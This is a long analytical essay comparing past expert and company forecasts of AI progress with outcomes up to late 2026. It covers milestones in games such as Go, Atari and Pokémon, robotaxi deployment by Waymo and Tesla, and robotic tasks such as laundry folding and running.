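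Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that early researchers wanted chess programs to examine only the moves a thoughtful person would consider, and that such programs never got far. In the late 1970s a team at Northwestern University did better by having the computer examine every legal move several turns ahead. Later measurements showed that each extra ply of search (one move by one player) made such a program 200 to 300 rating points stronger.

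That figure would have supported a much better forecast than Simon's. Running on a supercomputer, the Northwestern program won a tournament among players rated 1,800 to 2,000, and a world champion would be rated about 2,900. Closing a gap of 1,000 points would require searching three to five plies deeper. With the usual shortcuts, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by about six, so the computer would need to be roughly 400 to 8,000 times faster. If computers doubled in speed every two years, that would take 17 to 26 years, which would put a champion program between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. This calculation benefits from hindsight, and Deep Blue also gained from custom chips and better evaluation of positions. But forecasters in 1980 had a trend to extend, which Simon lacked in 1957.

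### Go before AlphaGo

The method that worked for chess did not work well for Go, because a Go player has about 200 moves to choose from on a typical turn, against 35 in chess, and counting the pieces does not show who is ahead. Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months.

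AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, a result its developers announced in January 2016 (Silver and Hassabis 2016, *AlphaGo*). It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and, according to AI Impacts, the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The table compares the win over Lee with six forecasts made before the Fan Hui match.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time until a program would beat top players | Error |
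|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | July 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | Underestimate, about 80 years |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, chess-computer engineer | 2007 | Within 10 years | None |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | 4 years | Overestimate, about 1 year |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | May 2014 | Maybe 10 years | Underestimate, about 8 years |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | About 10 years at the current rate | Underestimate, about 8 years |
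| Michael Bowling, games researcher | Early 2015 | At most 5 years | None |

The median forecast is 2022, six years too late, counting "within 10 years" as 2017 and "at most 5 years" as 2020. Without Hut, a fan of the game and not an AI researcher, the median is 2020. Experts therefore seem to have underestimated progress by a few years, but six forecasts that happened to survive in print are a poor sample. Bowling's forecast is weaker evidence than the rest, because a colleague recalled it only after AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui.

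The claim that experts in general expected to wait ten years for a computer to win at Go comes mostly from accounts written after the win. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected a win "in the next decade". According to Guinness World Records' *First AI to beat a 9-dan professional Go player*, people generally assumed that computers were a decade away from challenging even skilled players. Neither account cites a survey.

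Coulom's forecast probably did much to create this impression. He had written Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest Go programs, and he gave his estimate to Wired for a long article on computer Go, though he added that he did not like to make predictions. The Go press publicised the article (e.g. American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”*, 2014).

Coulom and Bostrom made their forecasts during a lull in computer Go. Programs had improved quickly from about 2005 thanks to Monte Carlo tree search, in which the computer plays out many random games from each possible move and favours the moves that win most often. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) reported that progress had since slowed. The best programs played like very strong amateurs, and the paper said only that programs would "eventually" match grand masters.

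Within months, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh introduced a new method, training a neural network to predict experts' moves. *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (American Go E-Journal, 2014) cited a December 2014 MIT Technology Review report that such networks looked set to beat the best players. AlphaGo combined tree search with two kinds of network, one to suggest moves and one to evaluate positions. The Edinburgh work gave forecasters over a year to revise a ten-year forecast.

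The old trend also reflected the work of one or two programmers at a time, using modest computers. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo and ran its largest version on 280 graphics chips. Extra hardware alone raised the program from amateur to professional strength. Bostrom explicitly made his forecast conditional on the existing rate of improvement, so it was wrong mainly because he didn't allow for a rich company joining in, rather than because he misjudged the trend.

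Hsu predicted the date correctly but got the method wrong. He expected a machine to win by brute force, searching perhaps 100 trillion positions a second, though he hoped a trillion would be enough. Deep Blue had searched 200 million a second. AlphaGo relied instead on learned judgement and a far more selective search. Hsu deserves some credit for expecting hardware to matter when leading Go programmers dismissed his approach, but his success is weak evidence that his reasoning would work for another game.

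### Winning under the survey's conditions

The 2016 survey of AI researchers opened less than two months after AlphaGo beat Lee, so the respondents knew that machines could win at Go. Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would manage something harder, beating the best players after only as many practice games as those players have had. They estimated that AlphaGo had played about 100 million games against itself, 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 that Lee had played in his life. The respondents' median forecast for the harder task was 2034.

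Other game tasks in the survey came with conditions too, and these decide most of the disputed verdicts.

| Task | Median date | Closest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players with human-scale practice | 2034 | AlphaGo, 2016 | It needed about 2,000 times as many games |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 | EfficientZero, 2021 | It had two hours' play |
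| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video | 2022 | AlphaStar, 2019 | It received game data and did not surpass the very best |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Entries in an academic contest | No program has beaten the best players |

A year after the survey, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself and learned to beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. That cut the gap between the number of games the program and a top human had played from a factor of 2,000 to about 100, much sooner than the researchers' forecast might suggest. A person who played ten games a day would still need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million.

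The two Atari tasks show how much a limit on practice matters. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the professional testers in 2020, five years before the median forecast date, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, or about 42 years at the consoles' normal speed. In the other task, an AI had only 20 minutes of play but only had to beat novices at half the games. EfficientZero matched or beat the testers on about half of a smaller set of 26 games after two hours of play. It might also have met the novice standard after 20 minutes, but the two-hour result doesn't establish that.

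Researchers surveyed in 2023 still thought the 20-minute task lay ahead. Grace and colleagues list it among the tasks that respondents gave at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, and describe it as a sign of substantial progress in learning from little data. In the respondents' view, the 2016 date had therefore been too early.

Scores without a practice limit were easier to predict because they followed a trend. In early 2016 Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, forecast mean and median Atari scores by extending past results along both a straight line and an exponential curve. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), he assessed a broader set of his AI forecasts and found a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than always answering 50%. He did best where he knew the field or could extend a measured trend, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts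 or a sense that a topic was fashionable.

In StarCraft 2, a fast-moving war game, a computer may win battles without a better strategy because it can issue commands faster and more precisely than any human. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players 5–0 in December 2018, but critics objected to its bursts of very rapid commands. DeepMind set stricter limits for a later version, which ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019. The survey task did not limit speed, but required the program to play from video of the screen and win at least half its games against the best players. A fast program with little strategic skill could therefore meet the survey's terms when a slower program with better strategy might not.

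The result can also depend on knowledge of a particular game. Both Atari tasks prohibit such knowledge, which made sense when programs started with no information about any game. The language models of 2026 were probably trained on guides to most Atari games. If one of them beat novices after 20 minutes, its prior knowledge would violate the condition as written, although human novices may read guides too.

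AlphaStar's ranking suggests that the StarCraft milestone was achievable, but DeepMind stopped entering the system in public games after 2019. That same year, OpenAI retired its system for Dota 2, another strategy game, after it beat the world champions. Because the survey was about feasibility, its 2022 date for StarCraft may have been about right even though nobody met it. The same could be true of Angry Birds, where the competitors have mostly been small academic teams. Go also looked ten years away when only small teams were working on it.

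### General models and unfamiliar games

AlphaGo and AlphaStar each played only one game. Recent forecasts concern general-purpose models that are not trained specifically for the game. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave about an 80% chance that such a model would match an average ten-year-old at Pokémon or a game of comparable difficulty by the end of the year. Her forecast allowed only generic supporting software that gave the model no more help than the public project Claude Plays Pokémon did.

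Cotra ruled that her prediction had come true within six months. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps spread over several months, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged game play to be a bit ahead of her predictions, and her odds support that. If she had spread her 80% probability evenly over the rest of the year, the chance of success would have reached 50% only in late August, two or three months after Claude finished the games.

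Cotra argues that Claude also learned the game with less computation than a child would need. She estimates that a child's brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 for each token, or piece of text, it processes. Claude would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computation as the child. This comparison leaves out the enormous amount of computation used to train the model and what the model learned from its training text, which almost certainly included advice on how to finish Pokémon.

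She tried to deal with that problem in her harder forecast. She gave about a 20% chance that AI would match a top player's win rate at Slay the Spire 2, a card game that had not yet come out. She assumed that the model would not have trained on guides to the game and that it would get time to practise, as a person would. In her August review, she described the target as a top player with 50 hours' experience, which is easier to match than one with no such limit.

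AI had not met even the easier version by 13 August. In one project, agents won six of ten attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 attempts two levels higher, despite using software tuned to the game. Cotra thought the agents had probably practised less than her forecast allowed, but doubted that more practice would have brought them up to a top player's standard. If AI still has not done the task by 31 December, her two forecasts about games will have an excellent average Brier score of 0.04.

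Cotra made two further predictions about AI designing games from a one-paragraph request. She gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to make a simple visual novel with two hours of play that was as good as the worst ones people buy. In August, she thought AI could probably do this with good supporting software. She gave a 20% chance that it would be able to make a text adventure or visual novel as good as games she admires, which it clearly could not do yet.

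The clearest recent test of learning is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, which penalises the extensive practice that AlphaGo and Agent57 relied on. At launch, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%.

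Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the result, and Mowshowitz reported it in November. The adapted setup makes the score hard to compare with other models' results. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, which is still a very large improvement on less than 1%.

This shows how quickly AI improved, but not that it beat a forecast. Showing that would require a prediction of the ARC-AGI-3 score made before the jump.

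The 2016 survey's closest task to ARC-AGI-3 was playing a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. The median forecast for this milestone was 2028. The survey's task included difficult games, many of which demand quick reactions or hours of planning, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzles. If ARC-AGI-3 counted, AI would have reached the milestone about two years early.

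The common view is only partly right about winning games. Experts tended to expect AI to win at Go a few years later than it did, and at the full set of Atari games five years later. But Simon and Newell were decades too early on chess, and the delays in StarCraft and Angry Birds may have more to do with labs' priorities than with AI's ability. Researchers in 2016 correctly expected AI to take longer to learn Go as fast as a person does than to win at it. AI can now learn simple, unfamiliar puzzles as fast as a person, but it has not yet shown that it can master Go from 50,000 games or become a top player of Slay the Spire 2 in 50 hours.

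## Self-driving cars

People usually cite driving as the task that AI took years longer to master than experts expected, the opposite of Go. The company leaders who promised driverless cars by about 2020 were wrong. But the date that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave for driverless trucks was later and has not arrived yet, and one of the best-known sceptics was too cautious about at least one milestone.

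### What the companies promised

Carmakers and technology companies made some of their boldest promises between 2016 and 2019. Several concerned robotaxis, meaning taxis that drive themselves.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Fields of Ford, August 2016 | A ride service by 2021 using cars with no steering wheel or pedals | Ford never launched one |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip by then |
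| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 41,000 rides a day in 2025 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020, about 1,300 in December 2026 |

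General Motors came closest, about three years late. It suspended Cruise, its self-driving car business, in late 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. It closed the business a year later.

The promises about numbers fell short by much more. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Tesla's robotaxi fleet has just over 1,300 vehicles (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Six years after Musk's deadline, Tesla has about one robotaxi for every 770 he promised.

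Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, keeps a list of twenty such predictions by executives, which he presents as a snapshot of the hype in 2017. Eighteen of them were due by 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he found that none of these had come true, even late. Brooks is a strict judge who doesn't accept that Waymo's cars are fully driverless. A more lenient judge would probably rule that a few of the predictions had come true some years late, but all the errors would still be overestimates.

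Company forecasts have become more accurate since robotaxis began carrying the public, though some are still too high. Brooks reports that in October 2025 Musk announced 500 robotaxis for Austin by the end of the year. A month later he talked about doubling the fleet to about 60. He also wanted Tesla to operate in six more cities by the end of 2025. It reached none of them in time, though it was operating in Dallas by the following December.

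Waymo added two cities in 2025, as promised. It promised five more for 2026, which would have brought its total to ten, and by the end of October it had 15. But in February it had also announced more than 20 additional cities for the year, including some abroad, and it is well short of that number. The Miami Herald (2026) reported in the spring that Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week and aimed to reach a million by the end of the year. That target now looks too high, because weekly rides in California, its largest market, rose only 8% between April and September.

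### What AI researchers expected

Independent forecasters made far fewer dated predictions than executives did. The best known comes from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, who gave machines a 50% chance of driving trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. About two months after the survey closed, Ford promised its driverless ride service for 2021. Trucks and taxis are different problems, but the researchers were not repeating the industry's dates.

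We don't yet know whether 2027 was too early. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. A truck that can drive one motorway can't yet replace truck drivers in general. But the survey asked about feasibility, so the date could prove right even if most trucks still have drivers in 2028.

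The claim that experts were wildly wrong about self-driving cars is therefore based mostly on forecasts by people who were selling the cars. The researchers' forecast may prove somewhat too early, but an error of a few years on an eleven-year forecast would be far smaller than Musk's.

### A sceptic's dates

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he was reacting to hype, including the fear that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. Most of his dates are marked "no earlier than", meaning he ruled out the event before that year. A few predictions also have a "by" date, the latest year in which he expected the event to happen.

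| Event in the United States | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Held, if Phoenix's suburbs don't count |
| A motorway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Held; none exists |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major cities | 2025 | Held; Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Almost certain to hold |
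| A major city closes a sizeable area to parking and human drivers | 2027 (and by 2031) | Too early to say |
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Arguably broken in 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Too early to say |

The prediction about 50 cities is the safest of those still open. Waymo would have to add 35 cities by the end of 2027, and its website lists only 15 more as "up next". Other companies could add to the total, but Tesla has mostly been entering cities that Waymo already serves or plans to serve.

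Brooks's prediction for 2021 was a closer call than it looks, because Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, less than three months before 2021. But the rides were in suburbs such as Chandler and Tempe, which most people wouldn't call major cities.

A "no earlier than" date can only be wrong if the event happens before that date. Someone who had written 2100 next to every item would have a perfect record so far. Brooks's correct dates therefore show that he was right to doubt the companies, but not that he knew when driverless taxis would arrive. He also gave no probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated.

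Brooks treats his own dates more as rough expectations than as strict lower limits. In 2018 he wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and he now calls this "way too optimistic" because the share is still around 8%. That criticism only makes sense if the date was an expectation, and on that reading his date of 2032 for taxis with a free choice of stops should count as too pessimistic. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, about five years after the date General Motors had promised for robotaxis in big cities and about eight years before Brooks's date.

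The sceptics' forecasts looked better in early 2024 than they did a year later. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated", because the authorities had ordered some robotaxis off the streets. A year later, Brooks himself wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032.

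He also seems to have underestimated Tesla. In 2025 he predicted that only Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, would determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", and he thought its planned robotaxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment and might never come. By December 2026, less than a year later, the car was operating in Austin and Dallas. Tesla's service is still small, so he may yet be right that only Waymo and Zoox will determine the outcome.

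### Do remote helpers count?

Brooks does not accept that Waymo has beaten his predicted date. He argues that in 2018 people understood a self-driving car to need no human input once it had its destination, whereas Waymo's cars request help from remote staff when their software is uncertain what to do. The staff can answer the car's queries or tell it where to go, but they don't steer it.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much this help can matter. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day and sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waiting at junctions blocked traffic, and Waymo had to suspend the service.

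Critics reply that Brooks has changed the terms. In calvinfo's discussion thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, the commenter bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. A disengagement usually means a test driver or the car switched off the automated system, so this figure leaves out most requests for advice.

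*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) has since provided a better figure, using data that Waymo files with California's regulator. Between July and September 2026, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, which is about once every 200 miles, or four times per 100 rides. Brooks had written that people believed remote help happened "every few miles". The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a car can perhaps get advice without stopping, but only the figure from the regulator's data is based on a count.

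By a rough calculation, this takes little labour. If each of the roughly 1,760 daily stops took five minutes of somebody's time, which is a guess, the total would be about 150 hours a day, or 18 eight-hour shifts. Drivers who managed 20 rides per shift would need more than 2,000 shifts to give the roughly 44,000 rides a day that Waymo gave in the state. Waymo has replaced nearly all of the driving, although it would need several times 18 people to cover busy periods and also pays others to clean the cars, tow them and shut doors that passengers leave open.

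The wording of the prediction also supports the critics. It required a driverless taxi service in a major city with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points, and the note beside it said that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this. It did not mention remote staff. In the annual review where he first had to deal with Waymo's success, Brooks added a new verdict, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look complete but involve hidden human help.

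His stronger argument, which he emphasizes less, is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. That is relevant to his 2018 wording, so it is fair to call the milestone only mostly achieved. But the remaining gap is a short walk, and it would be surprising if closing it took until 2032.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

| Service | Where it operates | Latest figures |
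|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US cities | 500,000 rides a week in spring 2026; over 300 million driverless miles by October |
| Tesla | Mostly Texas and Florida | About 1,300 vehicles; 10 million "autonomous" miles by December |
| Zoox | Small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco (January 2026) | Rides were free, for people who had applied |
| Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu | Mainly Chinese cities | About 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025 |

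The Waymo and Tesla mileages are not comparable. Waymo publishes the distance its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, which was 271.3 million miles by the end of June. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, put it above 300 million by late October. That is consistent with the 33.3 million miles Hubbard reports for California alone between July and September. Tesla has not said whether its 10 million includes miles with a safety monitor in the car. It probably does, because by 3 September the company had announced only its first million unsupervised miles, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

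Tesla is growing quickly from a low base. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) found in October that Tesla had driven further than Waymo in Austin for one week, but that Waymo was driving seven times as far as Tesla nationally.

Waymo's growth has been uneven. It began offering motorway trips to the public in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. The trips resumed at the end of July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). California rides fell over the summer, then reached a record 1.53 million in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state that quarter were without a passenger, up from 41% the quarter before.

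The median forecast among LEAP's experts was that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public's median was 12%. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024 and 500,000 in spring 2026. The later figure would be roughly 0.9% of US trips if the total market had stayed the same size.

Getting from 0.9% to 20% by the end of 2030 would require rides to double about once a year. Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025, so that is plausible. If rides instead grew by 50% a year, as they did in California up to September, the share would reach only about 6%, and both the experts and the public would have overestimated it. New cities should push national growth above California's, and Tesla may add to it. Losses could slow growth. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion between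 July and September on revenue of $372 million.

### Why driving took so long

A self-driving car can drive well for thousands of miles and still be much more dangerous than a human driver, because serious crashes are so rare. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable city streets have 0.21 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. The drive from Los Angeles to New York that Musk promised is about 2,800 miles, so a person would typically cover that distance about 1,700 times between serious crashes. Completing it once without a fault would have provided almost no evidence about the car's safety.

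To show that its cars have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers do, a company would have to drive them about 14 million miles without one. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the chance of driving n million miles without one is e^(−0.21n), which falls to 5% when n is 3.0 divided by 0.21, or about 14. Showing that the cars have only a tenth as many serious crashes as people would take about 143 million miles, again without a single one.

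Deaths are rarer still, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the same calculation gives 250 million miles without a death, or nearly 400 million with one.

These distances were out of reach when executives made their promises. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, mostly with people in the cars ready to take over. It completed its first million miles with nobody at the wheel only in early 2023, according to Waymo (2023). Nobody in 2016 could have known from road tests whether a system was safer than a human driver, and company leaders had little basis for naming a year.

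The evidence is now much better. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes in the 271.3 million miles they drove up to June 2026, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate is very likely less than a sixth of the human one. This is the company's own comparison, and it leaves out motorways, where the cars had problems. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That advantage is smaller but still large, and the study seems to have counted less serious crashes too.

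Making the cars safer also gets harder with each step, because engineers fix the common problems first. Suppose a car fails at one hazard that turns up every 1,000 miles, ten that each turn up every 100,000 miles, and a hundred that each turn up every 10 million miles. Fixing the first hazard cuts the failure rate by about nine-tenths. To cut it by nine-tenths again, engineers must fix the next ten, each of which takes 100,000 miles of driving on average to find. The remaining hundred take 10 million miles each. Simulations help, but mainly with hazards that somebody has already thought of or met.

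A car that has done the first of these steps drives all day without trouble, so it looks nearly finished. Someone judging by how fast it has improved would expect it to be ready within a year or two. I suspect this reasoning caused most of the honest error in the early forecasts.

The trouble on motorways followed this pattern. Waymo's cars were passing construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, but some had trouble with the few zones on motorways. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes: some cars failed to recognise the zone, and some put too much weight on avoiding other hazards and drove into it at speed. A rule that prevents one kind of crash can therefore cause another, which slows the last fixes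 further. When Waymo first opened its motorway service, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called motorway driving "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master", according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* (2025).

Companies also need permission in each place they operate, which adds further delay. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than other states do. California's regulator didn't approve Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026. Even with approval, Waymo admits passengers gradually. At the start of September, it began admitting people from the waiting lists in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It opened San Diego and Tampa to everyone six weeks later.

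At its current pace, Waymo covers 14 million miles in California in about six weeks, so it meets rare hazards far more often than it did in 2018 and can learn to handle them sooner. Forecasters who extrapolate from the slow progress of those years are likely to be too cautious, as Brooks was when he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026. But new conditions bring new hazards, and driving in Phoenix does little to prepare the cars for ice. Brooks noted in January that Waymo had not said when it would operate in cities with regular heavy snow. Denver is one such city, and its first winter of public rides has just begun.

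## Robots

Unlike self-driving cars, most useful robots have to pick things up and move them. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to master two such tasks, folding laundry and assembling Lego, several years before a two-legged robot could outrun people. Instead, the running came first, and sooner than the researchers expected, while progress in handling objects has so far been slower than they expected. Companies that build humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, have promised far more than they have delivered.

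### Four physical tasks

The 2016 survey included three physical tasks, and the 2023 survey added a fourth, wiring a house. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 forecasts as years after mid-2016, which the table converts to dates. In the 2023 survey, the median dates for the three older tasks were all within ten years.

| Task | 2016 median | 2023 median | Position in December 2026 | Error in the 2016 forecast |
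|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | Early 2022 | By 2033 | Robots fold clothes unaided, but slowly | Overestimate, nearly 5 years so far |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | Late 2024 | By 2033 | Robots copy small models | Overestimate, 2 years so far |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | Spring 2028 | By 2033 | A robot has beaten the human half-marathon record | Underestimate, about 2 years |
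| Wire a new house from a one-sentence request | Not asked | 2040 | No known demonstration | Not applicable |

In October 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking laundry out of a dryer and folding it into a stack without anyone steering it. But the survey's standard was the speed and quality of a shop worker, and the robots in such demonstrations are much slower. Weave Robotics began offering a stationary folding machine to homes in early 2026, though its staff correct the machine's mistakes remotely. The survey required only that a leading lab could meet the standard within a year if it tried. A lab might be able to close the gap in speed in that time, so the forecast may have been less wrong than it looks.

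Robots are further from assembling Lego sets. The survey mentioned a 2016 robot that could join single large bricks. In 2025 the start-up Generalist showed robot arms copying small Lego models that a person had just built. A set from a shop can have hundreds of parts, and errors accumulate. A robot that places each part correctly 99% of the time would finish fewer than 1% of 500-part sets without a mistake. To finish half of them, it would need to place 99.86% of parts correctly, or learn to notice and fix its mistakes. Few labs have much reason to work on Lego, so this date too could partly reflect a lack of interest.

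In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected house wiring to take AI 17 years, less time than either of two research-mathematics tasks. AI had done both mathematics tasks by 2026 but not the wiring, so the researchers were wrong about the order, though it is too early to judge their date for wiring. The 2016 group made a similar mistake within robotics when it put laundry and Lego ahead of running.

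### The running robots

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half-marathon in Beijing alongside human runners. Only six finished, according to Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Anyone watching could reasonably have thought 2028 was too early for a robot to beat the best humans.

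A year later, on 19 April 2026, a robot built by the phone maker Honor won the same event in 50 minutes 26 seconds while navigating on its own. The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds. More than 100 teams took part, up from about two dozen.

At the winner's average pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes. The Ugandan runner Joshua Cheptegei set a world record of 12 minutes 35 seconds for that distance on a track in 2020. A robot that can hold its pace for 21 km could very probably hold it for 5 km, so the main thing missing is the race the survey described.

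How early robots were in the 5 km race depends on which version of the forecast one uses. Alexander lists the 2016 forecast as 2026 instead of 2028, perhaps because his figures leave out respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years. By his date, the researchers were exactly right. In 2023, neither he nor Levermore counted any of the survey's three robot tasks as achieved, but robots have since achieved the running task.

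Another robot has run fast times at shorter distances, so the half-marathon wasn't a freak result. Global Times (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a robot sports event in August, compared with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds. It also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, about five seconds faster than any human has run it. Chinese state media supply most of these times, but the Associated Press also reported the 100-metre result, in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026).

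These races show that robots can run fast and balance well, and that at least one could find its own way round a course. The races provide little evidence about whether robots can do useful work. A robotics expert told Nautilus that robots are very good at moving around and at acrobatics, but that this doesn't make them even close to humans in dexterity, which many jobs require.

### Brooks's dates for robots

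Rodney Brooks's 2018 predictions included four robot abilities that require working in homes or using hands. Most of the dates, like those he gave for cars, are the earliest years he considered possible. He reviewed the predictions in the summer of 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Ability | No earlier than | His assessment in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Still open |
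| Moving around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No laboratory demonstration |
| Physical care of elderly people, covering several tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Carrying a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory 2025, in use 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

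Brooks marked his two 2028 deployment dates as correct 18 months early, and he is very likely right that neither robot will be in use by then. But he also says that both will take much longer than he thought in 2018, and that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger". If his dates are read as expectations, several were too early. He made these predictions to counter hype, so errors in this direction are some of the best evidence that useful robots have been slow to arrive.

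He may be judging the laboratories too harshly, though. He dismisses the homes in companies' videos as movie sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in real homes that were not in their training data. Those robots moved on wheels and couldn't climb stairs, so they did not meet his description of getting around almost any home, but working in an unfamiliar home is an important part of the problem.

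Brooks's case is stronger on delivery robots. In 2019 a carmaker and a robot company released a staged film of a humanoid stepping out of a van and carrying a parcel up three steps to a front door. Brooks thinks the industry is not much closer to doing this in real life. The wheeled robots that now bring food in some cities need at least three people for every delivery: one to load the food, a customer to take it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble.

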